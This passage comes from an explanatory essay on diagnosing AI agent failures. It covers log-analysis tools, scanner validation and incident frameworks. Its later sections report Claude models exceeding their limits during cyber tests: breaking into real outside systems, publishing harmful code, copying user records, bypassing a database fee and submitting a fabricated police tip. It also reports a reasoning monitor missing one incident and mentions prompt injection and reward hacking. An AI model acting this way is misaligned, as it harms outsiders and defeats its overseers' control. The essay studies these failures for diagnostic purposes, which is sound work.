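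*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause without rerunning the agent. It starts from the user's complaint, or from the known failure if there was no complaint, and traces which earlier steps could have led to it. A language model then proposes up to four repairs and judges whether each would have resolved the problem with few changes. On the two parts of Who&When, the method found the annotated step 36.59% and 13.51% more often, in relative terms, than the best competing method on each part. It therefore matches annotators better, but these results don't show that any of the repairs would have worked.

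For some runs, a judgement of this kind may be the only option. The shop can't unsend an email to find out what would have happened without it, and Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope for the same reason. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of how agents spend their resources, add two more obstacles to rerunning an agent: hidden state and outside services that change between runs. *Repair or Resample?* reports an example involving an outside service, in which Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but refused it during the replay for exceeding a limit on requests. A test copy of the shop's systems would avoid irreversible actions and some of the changes between runs, if it behaves like the real systems.

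Rerunning an agent from a changed step requires a copy of the system's state that was saved before the failure or can be rebuilt. Ma and colleagues couldn't replay the failed runs published with Who&When and MAST because the logs contained the agents' messages but not the state of the browser or the rest of the system. They had to run the tasks again, saving the state at every step, and wait for new failures.

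## What do trace-analysis tools do, and what must a log contain?

Trace-analysis tools search thousands of stored runs for patterns that the user describes, usually by having a judge model read each run. They find examples quickly and can estimate how common a kind of error is. The estimate is only as reliable as the definition given to the judge, the human labels used to check the judge, and the records in the log. The tools compared here work on finished logs, so a replay is still needed to test any causes they suggest.

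### Open questions, fixed questions and written rules

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, suits a team that doesn't yet know what it is looking for. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a system for analysing agents' behaviour and intervening on it. In the current version, the user asks a question such as "why does this model fail at this task?", and a coding agent turns it into a script. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the script has two kinds of step. Queries select runs or earlier results from a database, and readings send them to a judge model. In one example, a query selects 100 runs, 100 separate readings each summarise the agent's mistakes in a sentence or two, and a final reading sorts the summaries into five to ten groups.

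The groups help find common problems, but the model makes up new groups each time, so two analyses may divide the same failures differently. A team that wants comparable figures can fix the group names and run another reading in which the model must choose among them. In the example's final reading, the model also receives only the summaries. If an earlier reading misdescribed a mistake, the model can't correct the description, and, as Transluce warns, it can cite only what it received directly.

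Docent used to emphasise a different process, in which an assistant helped the user refine the judge's instructions. It proposed a definition, asked about borderline cases and revised the wording when the user disagreed with a verdict. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way of working, and instead has users review and edit the reading steps. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) says that coding agents can parse data wrongly or cherry-pick examples, and that neither problem is visible in the final output, so Docent displays every step with its inputs and results.

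Inspect Scout, which Meridian Labs built with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), suits a team that already has a precise question. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool's basic unit is the scanner, a function that reads a run and returns a value. Some scanners search for a text pattern such as "permission denied". Others ask a judge model a question and return a yes or no, a number or a category, with an explanation and references to the relevant messages. A scanner can also read single messages or tool calls.

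AgentPex checks an agent's run against the rules the agent was supposed to follow (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026, *Willful Disobedience*). A language model extracts explicit rules, such as "make only one tool call at a time", from the agent's instructions and tool definitions. It also predicts from the task which calls the agent should make and what the final state should be. Judge models then score the run from 0 to 100 on each set of rules. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score on any critical set.

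In one τ²-bench run, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel two duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right ones and earned full marks from the benchmark. AgentPex scored the run 85, partly because the agent never looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with full marks, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Many of the model's breaches were minor. Of the 723 that AgentPex recorded across all of its runs, 449 consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

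AgentPex can't separate a deliberate violation, which the paper's title implies, from a lapse in which the agent lost track of the rule, because both leave the same record in the log. Its planning score measures how closely the agent's calls match a plan that another model, GPT-5 mini, wrote. An agent can depart from that plan because it chose badly, slipped, or found a different route that works, and the score doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

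| | Docent | Inspect Scout | AgentPex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A collection of runs and an open question | Runs and a scanner | A run, with its instructions, tool definitions and task |
| What comes out | Judgements, groups of failures and a report with citations | A table of values with explanations | Broken rules and scores |
| Does it name a step? | It cites passages, and names a decisive step only if asked | It cites messages, and names a decisive step only if asked | It locates broken rules but doesn't choose the decisive one |
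| Can it rerun the agent? | Not within an analysis plan | No | No |
| What supports its accuracy? | The user's inspection of steps and citations | The user's own labelled examples | A small manual check and a comparison with τ²-bench results |

Of the three tools, only AgentPex has general accuracy figures, and they are modest. People checked 13 of the violations it had flagged in telecom runs, and all were real. They checked only two runs that it had passed, too few to tell us much about how many violations it misses. Sharma and colleagues used one of its scores to predict which of 424 runs had failed, and the result was 0.680 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting failure is a hard test for a tool that checks procedure, and some wrong outcomes, such as an incorrect entry in the airline's database, don't appear in the conversation at all.

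AgentPex is cheap enough for routine use. Checking a run takes about nine model calls and costs $0.019, or $190 for 10,000 runs. AgentRx, which looks for the critical failure rather than every broken rule, costs roughly ten times as much per run.

### From a question to a validated scanner

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), from AISI and several partners, sets out a procedure for building scanners. It illustrates the procedure with Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. The agents' scores were unexpectedly low.

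1. **Define the purpose.** The team wanted to know whether the evaluation had worked as intended.
2. **Prepare the logs.** They put the runs in a database, standardised the fields and removed incomplete runs.
3. **Explore.** They read some low-scoring runs and saw agents decline steps as "too dangerous". A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed those in other words.
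4. **Refine the question.** They narrowed it to whether refusals were affecting the results.
5. **Build the scanner.** A judge model sorted each run into no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or critical refusal. They tried it on 10 runs and then 20. The judge sometimes carried on with the security challenge instead of grading it, so they clarified its prompt.
6. **Validate it.** They compared its answers with human labels on 400 samples.
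7. **Use the results.** They could now rerun the tasks that agents had refused, or test whether some tasks provoke more refusals than others.

The scanner was 99.0% accurate on the four categories. A scanner for planning errors will probably be much less accurate. A single researcher labelled the refusals, because whether an agent refused is fairly objective. For labels that depend more on judgement, Dubois and colleagues recommend having several people label the data without seeing the scanner's results.

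The second step also needs care in a study of failures, because removing incomplete runs can hide loops, as it probably did in the command-line study.

During validation, the team noticed that some agents gave up by claiming the challenge was unsolvable. They added this to the definition of indirect refusal and reran the scanner on the validation set. This improved the definition, but a team can't use the same labels to revise a scanner and then test it independently. It should set some labelled runs aside until it has finished changing the scanner.

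For planning errors, a separate scanner for each of the five step-labelling questions is probably better than one broad question. Dubois and colleagues report that splitting a complex judgement may make it more reliable, although findings differ. They also suggest having the judge explain its reasoning and cite the relevant lines before giving a verdict, because judges sometimes report things that aren't in the log.

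Scout can automatically compare a scanner's findings with human labels, but a match may not show that the scanner found the right step. According to Meridian Labs' *Validation*, when a scanner returns several findings with the same label, one finding with the expected value is enough to pass. If the human label covers the whole run, a scanner that marks ten steps as planning errors passes whenever the run contains a planning error, even if the error is in none of those steps. To test whether the scanner locates errors correctly, the team has to label individual messages.

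### How a scanner's mistakes distort the count

Suppose a team draws 100 failed runs at random, labels them by hand and then applies its planning-error scanner. The figures are invented.

| | Planning error, according to people | No planning error, according to people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner flags the run | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Scanner doesn't flag it | 4 | 68 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

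Precision is the share of flagged runs that contain a planning error, here 16 / 28 = 57%. Recall is the share of runs with a planning error that the scanner flags, or 16 / 20 = 80%. The scanner's labels match the human labels on 84 runs, only 4 more than if it had never flagged anything.

The scanner reports that 28% of failures contain a planning error, when the true figure is 20%. The size of this distortion depends on how common planning errors are. The scanner also raises a false alarm on 12 of the 80 other runs, or 15%, so the share it reports is

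reported share = 0.80 × true share + 0.15 × (1 − true share)

| True share | Share the scanner reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.3% | 22% |
| 10% | 21.5% | 37% |
| 20% | 28.0% | 57% |
| 60% | 54.0% | 89% |

The same scanner overstates the share of planning errors when they are rare and understates it when they are common. It also makes improvements look smaller than they are. If a developer halves the true share from 20% to 10%, the reported share falls only from 28% to 21.5%, and the developer might abandon a change that worked.

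The formula can be turned round to correct the reported share, as the developer guide *Validating Evaluators (Python)* does for production data:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For a reported share of 21.5%, this gives (0.215 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 10%, the true share. But 100 labels leave a lot of uncertainty. The recall figure comes from only 20 runs, and its 95% interval is about 58% to 92%. If the real false-alarm rate were 20%, which is consistent with these labels, the corrected share would be 2.5%. The correction also assumes that the scanner has the same error rates on the new runs. A new judge model, or a new agent that explains itself differently, could change both rates.

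The choice of runs to label can also distort the recall estimate. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling from every category, including runs that the scanner didn't flag, so that rare cases appear. If the team labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, it would find about 29 planning errors among the flagged runs and 3 among the unflagged ones, and recall would seem to be 91%. But the unflagged sample represents a much larger part of the collection, so weighting the two groups by their real sizes corrects the estimate to about 80%.

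### When the environment is at fault

Some failures that look like the agent's mistakes are caused by the task's setup. Transluce ran Docent on GPT-4o's logs from InterCode, a benchmark that researchers often use to assess the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Transluce found that the agent had tried to use software packages missing from the test environment. Adding the packages raised the solve rate from 68.6% to 78%, reducing failures by about 30%.

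An annotator who saw only those failed commands might have concluded that the agent made them up. Whether that is fair depends on what the agent had been told about its environment. Scout has a ready-made scanner for such cases, and UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* suggests making available any tools the scanner finds missing.

Newer benchmarks have similar problems. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with automated checks and a judge model, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After they fixed the defects, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. A defective benchmark may therefore show which agent is better but mislead readers about why agents fail.

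Other failures are harder to classify as planning or execution errors. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, and a summary of Transluce's analysis on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* attributes the drop to time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. A developer then knows to look at the time-outs, but still has to find their cause. The limit may have been too short, or the agent may have chosen an unnecessarily slow approach, which would be a planning error.

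### What to save

Each kind of record helps to separate particular errors. The last column applies them to the lamp shop.

| What to save | What it helps to tell apart | Question it answers for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The exact input to the model at every step | A misreading from missing information | Did the order record reach the model, or had the scaffold cut it to save space? |
| Tool definitions | An invented call from a badly described tool | Did the definition of `refund` explain how to number the lines? |
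| Raw results, including error messages | A misreading from a faulty service | Did the payment service report that it was busy, or that it refused the refund? |
| Every plan, and the step at which it changed | A planning error from an execution error | Had the agent settled on line 1 or line 2 before the call? |
| Versions of the model, instructions, scaffold, tools and task | A change in the agent from a change around it | Did someone renumber the order lines last week? |
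| The state of the system before each action that alters it | A cause from a coincidence, through replay | Can the shop restore its order system to the moment before the refund? |

A log should record the model's input at each step, because the scaffold may shorten or summarise the history first, and the saved conversation is then not enough to recover what the model received. The judge that Chen and colleagues tested found the decisive step much less often without these inputs. Some commercial tools already display them. Salesforce's *AgentLens Debug Agentforce with Interactive Visualizations* (2026) describes a viewer that shows the exact system prompt, each tool's inputs and outputs, and the variables that changed.

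The judge model must also receive these records. Scout's function for converting messages to text omits system messages by default, which often contain the agent's rules. Without the refund policy, the judge can't determine whether the agent broke it. Docent also omits information about the whole run, such as its score, unless the user includes it.

Raw results can matter in ways that nobody expects when designing the log. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark", which could have revealed to the model that it was being tested. Dubois and colleagues report that researchers noticed this only later. A log that recorded only "error" would have omitted the file path.

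Recording plans takes the most deliberate effort, because many agents never state one clearly. As in the poker experiment, the scaffold can prompt the agent to state its current decision on a separate line. The scaffold should save that line each time it changes, along with the observation just before it. For replay, the saved state should also include the position in any random number sequence.

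Complete logs also contain customers' names, addresses and order numbers. Dubois and colleagues include filtering out personal information in their preparation step, but removing every identifier can destroy evidence of an error. If the refund agent looks up order 7361 instead of 7316, replacing both numbers with "[order number]" hides the mistake. Giving each number its own consistent label, such as "order A" and "order B", still shows that the agent used the wrong number, but not that it swapped two digits.

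## How far do these categories explain real incidents?

The categories only partly explain real incidents, because none of them describes an agent that deliberately works around a restriction it knows about. An agent can also cause harm while completing its task, in which case no step made the task fail.

Suppose the lamp shop doesn't allow refunds at weekends. On a Sunday, the agent refunds the €40 for the blue lamp using a manager's password it found in an old support note. A test of the final result would count this run as a success. If the shop replayed the run and made the agent wait until Monday, the success rate would fall, so the right decision would be scored as a mistake. To investigate the incident, the shop has to measure harm instead of success. The decisive step is then the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the harm.

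*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which is any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people, property, rights, the environment or critical infrastructure. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Neither definition refers to whether the system completed its task.

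### System, context and cognition

Ezell and colleagues look for causes in three places, and expect most incidents to have causes in more than one.

| Type of cause | What it includes | Information that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, the scaffold | System prompts, scaffold logs, documentation, records of changes |
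| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available to the agent | User prompts, outside content that the agent received, tool versions, permissions, errors and state |
| Cognitive errors | Errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action | The agent's reasoning, responses and actions |

The agent's reasoning and actions can help identify system and contextual factors. Investigators may also need the exact model version, its settings and access to the model to reconstruct an incident.

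The four cognitive errors are close to the categories used for failed tasks. The paper illustrates them with a coding agent that adds payments to a web application. If the agent overlooks an existing part of the code, it makes an observation error. If it doesn't realise that subscriptions require repeated billing, it makes an understanding error, which resembles a misreading. If it builds its own card form instead of using a safer ready-made one, it makes a decision error, which is a kind of planning error. If it leaves out the code for handling failures, it makes an execution error.

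Ezell and colleagues link user prompts and outside content only to contextual factors, but investigators also need this information to tell whether the agent overlooked a warning or never received it.

The framework has no separate category for deliberate violations. This matters in the paper's case study, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information. Based on the public evidence, Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues list both as cognitive errors and say that investigators would need the activity logs and reasoning to learn more.

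### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had such records when it wrote *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The assessment covers four incidents, involving seven runs, in which Claude models entered outside computer systems without permission. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

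In each test, the model had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The prompts didn't specify which systems the models could attack, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with released versions.

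The table separates what three of the models saw, concluded and did from what had gone wrong in the test setup.

| | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it observed | Many signs of the real internet | Mixed signs, most of them pointing to the real internet | A real company with almost the same name as the fictional target |
| How it weighed the evidence | It treated nearly everything as part of an elaborate simulation | It ran tests and concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the internet | It accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
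| What it chose to do | It published harmful code that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | It broke into unrelated systems, and stopped when it recognised a real company | It copied user records and deleted an account |
| What was wrong with the setup | The internet connection was open | The connection was open, and the practice target shut down after 24 hours | The internet connection was open |

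The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer complete the task, and tried to end the run. The command for doing so didn't work because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and at other points in the run it broke into an outside system.

In two of these incidents, an annotator who looked only for the cause of the failed task would miss the cause of the harm. The research model's task became impossible when its target shut down, but the model didn't break into other systems until almost 300 actions later. Opus 4.6 may have made an execution error when it cut off its target, but that error harmed nobody outside the test.

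In the framework's terms, the open connection, the unclear limits and the 24-hour shutdown are contextual factors, and the broken command for ending the run is a fault in the scaffold. The cognitive errors are mostly in understanding and decision-making. The models usually had the relevant evidence, and they carried out many of the harmful actions competently.

An accidental internet connection can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model exceeded the test's intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Internet access made harm possible, but the model stayed within the limits in the other 34 runs.

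### Did false beliefs cause the harm?

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to models' false beliefs about their environment. In July 2026, Anthropic took a similar view, describing the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written.

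Automated monitors can make the same mistake. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that read the models' reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic got better evidence by showing each tool result from the Mythos 5 run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly reasoned that the systems were real for only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the evidence, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the misreading. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% while it was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

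Anthropic also edited the transcripts at important points and had the models continue from there, a form of counterfactual replay:

- **Mythos 5:** With stronger signs of the real internet, the share of continuations in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.
- **Research model:** It stopped its attack in 5.5% of continuations from the point where it had originally stopped. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the target was real into the model's reasoning, it stopped every time.
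- **Opus 4.7:** It interacted with the real company's system in about 69% of continuations. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and an explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero.

For Opus 4.7, the most useful label is an unchecked assumption about permission. The model raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

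"Misreading" describes both of the other runs, but it explains the research model's conduct better than that of Mythos 5, which often went ahead even when it acknowledged that the target might be real. Mythos 5's beliefs still had some influence, because a direct statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the code by its original route. In 22% of the continuations with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to publish the code instead.

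The two models may be more alike than these results suggest. Inserting a conclusion into a model's reasoning is a much stronger intervention than giving the model evidence to interpret. When Anthropic gave the research model only unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, the model also left the real targets alone and looked for simulated ones.

These experiments are informative but imperfect. The edited transcripts already contained misconduct, which may have encouraged more, and another model simulated the tool results in longer continuations. Anthropic was also investigating its own models and relied heavily on language models to grade the results. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

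### When an agent works around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less severe cases. Claude models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data restricted by a token or fee, and got around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic attributed most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping.

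Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for sending police tips about an unsolved homicide. The model's instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form.

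The model therefore did what it was asked and still caused an incident. It made up the sighting, and choosing that form for an example was poor planning. Calling this a deliberate violation is harder, because the instructions could be read as allowing the submission. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal.

Another case is better described as a violation. During a researcher's statistics project, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. If the plan worked as intended, this was neither a planning error nor an execution error.

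The failure can still count as a planning error if the goal includes the restriction. If the goal was to get the data on the agency's terms, a plan that avoids the fee can't achieve it. This is reasonable, since users rarely want an agent to complete a task by any available means. But it puts an agent that doesn't know about the fee in the same category as one that knows and avoids paying. Telling the first agent about the fee might solve the problem, but telling the second wouldn't help because it already knows.

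A separate category is therefore useful, as it is in the study of human error. An annotator could label an agent's action a violation when three things are true:

1. A restriction applied to the action.
2. The run shows that the agent knew about it.
3. The agent chose a way around it when it could have stopped or asked for permission.

The second condition is the hardest to establish. Agents are supposed to overcome some obstacles, but they can't always tell whether a fault or a rule has blocked a request. An agent should try again if the lamp shop's payment service is busy, but stop if the shop has suspended refunds. If both produce the message "request failed", an agent that looks for another way to issue a refund may not know it is breaking a rule.

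The September incidents also show why a yes-or-no label isn't enough. "You have no internet access" describes the environment but doesn't prohibit using the internet. Yet soon after Mythos 5 encountered signs that the internet was real, it wrote that publishing its code there would be a real attack and not okay. It then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Because it had identified the action as wrong and had reason to suspect that it was about to take it, its conduct falls somewhere between an honest mistake and a knowing violation, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

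Annotators could record, separately from the main error label, whether the agent was unaware of a restriction, had reason to suspect it applied, or knew it did. They could then still label an error as a misreading without hiding that the agent had ignored a warning.

Some apparent violations may be closer to lapses. Anthropic added a message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the message came right before its decision, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between, although the message was still in its history. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined closely.

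### Poor judgment or misaligned aims?

An agent with poor judgment has acceptable priorities but gets the facts wrong. An agent with "misaligned aims" may have a goal of its own, or it may pursue the goal it was given with too little concern for the harm it causes. The first kind includes cases that Anthropic elsewhere calls agentic misalignment, such as when a model disobeys a user to protect another model.

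A simple decision model shows how poor judgment differs from too little concern for harm. Let *p* be the probability that a target is real, *H* the harm of attacking a real target, and *B* the benefit of completing the task. Going ahead is worthwhile only if

B > p × H

An agent with poor judgment underestimates *p*, while one with too little concern for harm may estimate *p* correctly but give *H* too little weight.

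In one follow-up conversation, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding despite that risk, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. At 5%, proceeding makes sense only if the possible harm is less than about 20 times the benefit; at 1%, the limit is about 100 times. Publishing harmful code for strangers to install is probably more than 100 times as bad as failing a practice exercise, so the decision was reckless even by the model's own estimate. This comparison is rough because the model was only registering an account at that point and wrote that it would stop if it met what looked like genuine identity checks.

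The evidence for poor judgment is strongest for the research model. It used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet was real, and eventually stopped when it recognised a company. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end an impossible task without penalty, the model did so in every rerun within four turns of discovering its target was gone. An agent determined to attack outside systems would have little reason to take that option. Opus 4.7 also responded strongly to evidence that it lacked permission, which suggests that it cared about having permission even though it rarely checked.

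Mythos 5 provides the best case for misaligned aims, meaning too little concern for harm. Stronger evidence of risk made it more likely to acknowledge the risk but didn't reduce its harmful actions. When it admitted that harm was possible and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic told it that operators wouldn't read the answer (27% compared with 13%). This could mean it was holding back its concerns, although Anthropic describes the effect as small. Tests of the model's internal activations pointed in the same direction but were inconclusive.

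There is little evidence that any of these models had a goal of its own. In all four incidents they kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. Most plausibly, the research model and Opus 4.7 mainly showed poor judgment, while Mythos 5 combined a biased reading of the evidence with too little concern for harm.

More experiments could test this reading by changing one part of the decision at a time. If correcting the agent's belief about the target stops the harmful action, poor judgment is the better explanation. If the agent accepts that the target is real and continues anyway, its priorities are probably the cause. Researchers could also keep the probability of harm fixed and vary its severity, since an agent that takes harm into account should become more cautious as the severity increases. To look for a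 separate goal, they could remove the assigned task and see whether the agent still tries to do the same thing.

Simulations make such tests safe but harder to interpret. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the results can't show whether the models would recognise a real system and stop.

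## Which part of the system should be changed after a diagnosis?

The best part to change is the one where a fix prevents the most damage for the effort it takes, which is often not the part where the error appeared. A developer can change the user's request, the prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the tools, the context management (the code that controls how much of the history is included in the model's input), the rest of the scaffold, or the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The weights are usually harder to change than the other five, and harder to change back.

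### Why the repair can be somewhere else

As with the five wrong refunds, the same symptom can require different repairs depending on its cause. In an example from *ProbeAgent* (2026), a system for discovering and diagnosing agent failures, an output file may be missing because the agent never exported its result or because the write failed. Reminding the agent to export its result would help only in the first case.

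An error can also surface in an agent that didn't cause it. In an example from *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent makes a false claim and a second repeats it. A developer who blames the second agent will work on a component that only passed the error on.

Even when a diagnosis identifies the right step, knowing the kind of error only narrows the choice of repair. If an agent misreads a result, clearer tool output is the obvious repair but may not be enough. *SCOPE* (2025) reports over 70 cases in which agents misused a tool even though the error message listed the valid options. It also reports that some agents responded to errors by inventing data. The repair also depends on whether information was missing or overlooked, a distinction drawn by Bi and colleagues. If the order record never reached the model, the shop should fix whatever removed it. If the record did reach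 the model, sending it again may only add clutter.

A stricter interface seems the natural fix for invalid calls, but it can miss valid calls that request the wrong thing. A practitioner quoted in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* says many failures "are not syntax errors but cases where the LLM output looks correct". For example, a strict `refund` tool that rejects calls with no line number would still accept a call to refund line 2 when line 2 is the wrong lamp.

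Malformed output was rare in the large studies, but it can cause many of the failures in a particular system. *MASLab* (2025) examined an outlier, the multi-agent system AgentVerse running on a 14-billion-parameter model, and attributed 22% to 57% of its failures to formatting errors, depending on the benchmark. Failed calls that stay in an agent's history can also lower its later success. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), inserting failed calls and their error messages into the history reduced success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral text of the same length.

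### Better instructions or a different team?

Cemri and colleagues used their failure labels to redesign two systems, and compared new prompts with a new team structure. In the first system, built with the framework AG2, a student agent and an assistant that can run code solve mathematics problems together. The new prompt had a clearer layout and a section on checking the answer. The new structure had a solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. The researchers ran each version six times on 200 problems.

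The second system, ChatDev, imitates a software company. Under its new prompts, only the senior role could end a discussion, and reviewers had to look for unusual cases. Its new structure repeated the work in a loop until the agent acting as chief technology officer accepted the reviews or the loop reached a maximum number of rounds.

| Version | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o | ChatDev, ProgramDev tasks | ChatDev, HumanEval tasks |
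|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Better prompts | 89.75% | 89.00% | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New structure | 85.50% | 88.83% | 40.6% | 91.5% |

With GPT-4, the better prompt raised the score by five points, while the new structure's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. With GPT-4o, the two changes worked about equally well. On ChatDev's program-writing tasks, the new structure succeeded on only two more programs than the better prompts did. The scores correspond to 8 successes out of 32 for the original system, 11 with better prompts and 13 with the new structure. I don't think these results favor prompts or structure in general, because the best repair for the same diagnosis, poor verification, varied with the model and the task.

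*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) automated this kind of redesign. A program proposed new versions of a multi-agent system, and a judge model scored each one as 1 / (1 + number of MAST failures found). Success on program-writing tasks rose from 40% to 47% with better context management, then to 53% with better verification and communication. The next version removed verification, and success fell to 30%. The score did not measure whether the programs worked, and the paper warns that such a search needs limits to prevent reward hacking, where a system raises its score without doing the job better.

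### Changing what the model sees

ContextEvo, the method in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, keeps the model fixed and changes only the context management. For each suspicious decision, it reconstructs the context available to the model and checks whether the information needed was missing, degraded, buried or polluted. It then searches for the responsible code, which may control how information enters the context, how the scaffold maintains the history, or how agents share it.

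ContextEvo compares failed runs with successful ones to avoid blaming context for every failure. If the comparison doesn't show whether context was the cause, it uses the single-decision replay described earlier, with at most five samples of each version. A language model then edits the code, or leaves it alone if the evidence is too weak.

The researchers used some tasks to design the changes and reserved others for testing. After two rounds with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores on the reserved tasks rose from 40.4% to 45.0% for long command-line work, from 72.3% to 75.4% for software engineering, and from 82.7% to 85.7% for web research. The software engineering gain is two more tasks out of 65, and the web research gain is three more questions out of 98. Each task and question was attempted once, so these two gains could easily be luck.

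The reserved tasks were needed to detect a change that made the agent worse. After the first round with GPT-5.6 Luna, the score rose from 35.5% to 46.1% on the web questions used to design the change but fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on the reserved questions. A developer who tested only on the original failures would have adopted the change. Replay seems to have reduced this problem. For the command-line tasks, one round of changes without replay scored slightly higher than with it on the design tasks (48.6% compared with 47.0%) but much lower on the reserved ones (35.3% compared with 43.1%).

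The changes also didn't transfer well to other kinds of work. The policy learned on command-line tasks reduced Luna's software engineering score by 8 points.

Adding written advice was no safer. The agent's average score fell from 0.417 to 0.370 when it received procedures distilled from the same command-line runs. It opened a procedure in only 20 of the 44 runs available for inspection. In one of those 20, it followed the advice until its local checks passed but never confirmed that its patch would apply to a clean copy of the code.

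Replacing the scaffold made a larger difference. With the same weights, Luna scored 13.3% on the software tasks in the original scaffold, 14.2% after ContextEvo's changes and 44.3% in Codex. In Codex, Luna solved at least 35 of the 98 tasks it had failed in the original scaffold, so at least a third of those failures don't show a fixed limit of the model.

### Feedback that repairs one run

*AgentDebug* finds the root-cause error, gives the agent feedback on it, and lets the agent continue from that point. The feedback raised task success by 26% in relative terms across ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop, an increase that would take a 50% success rate to 63%.

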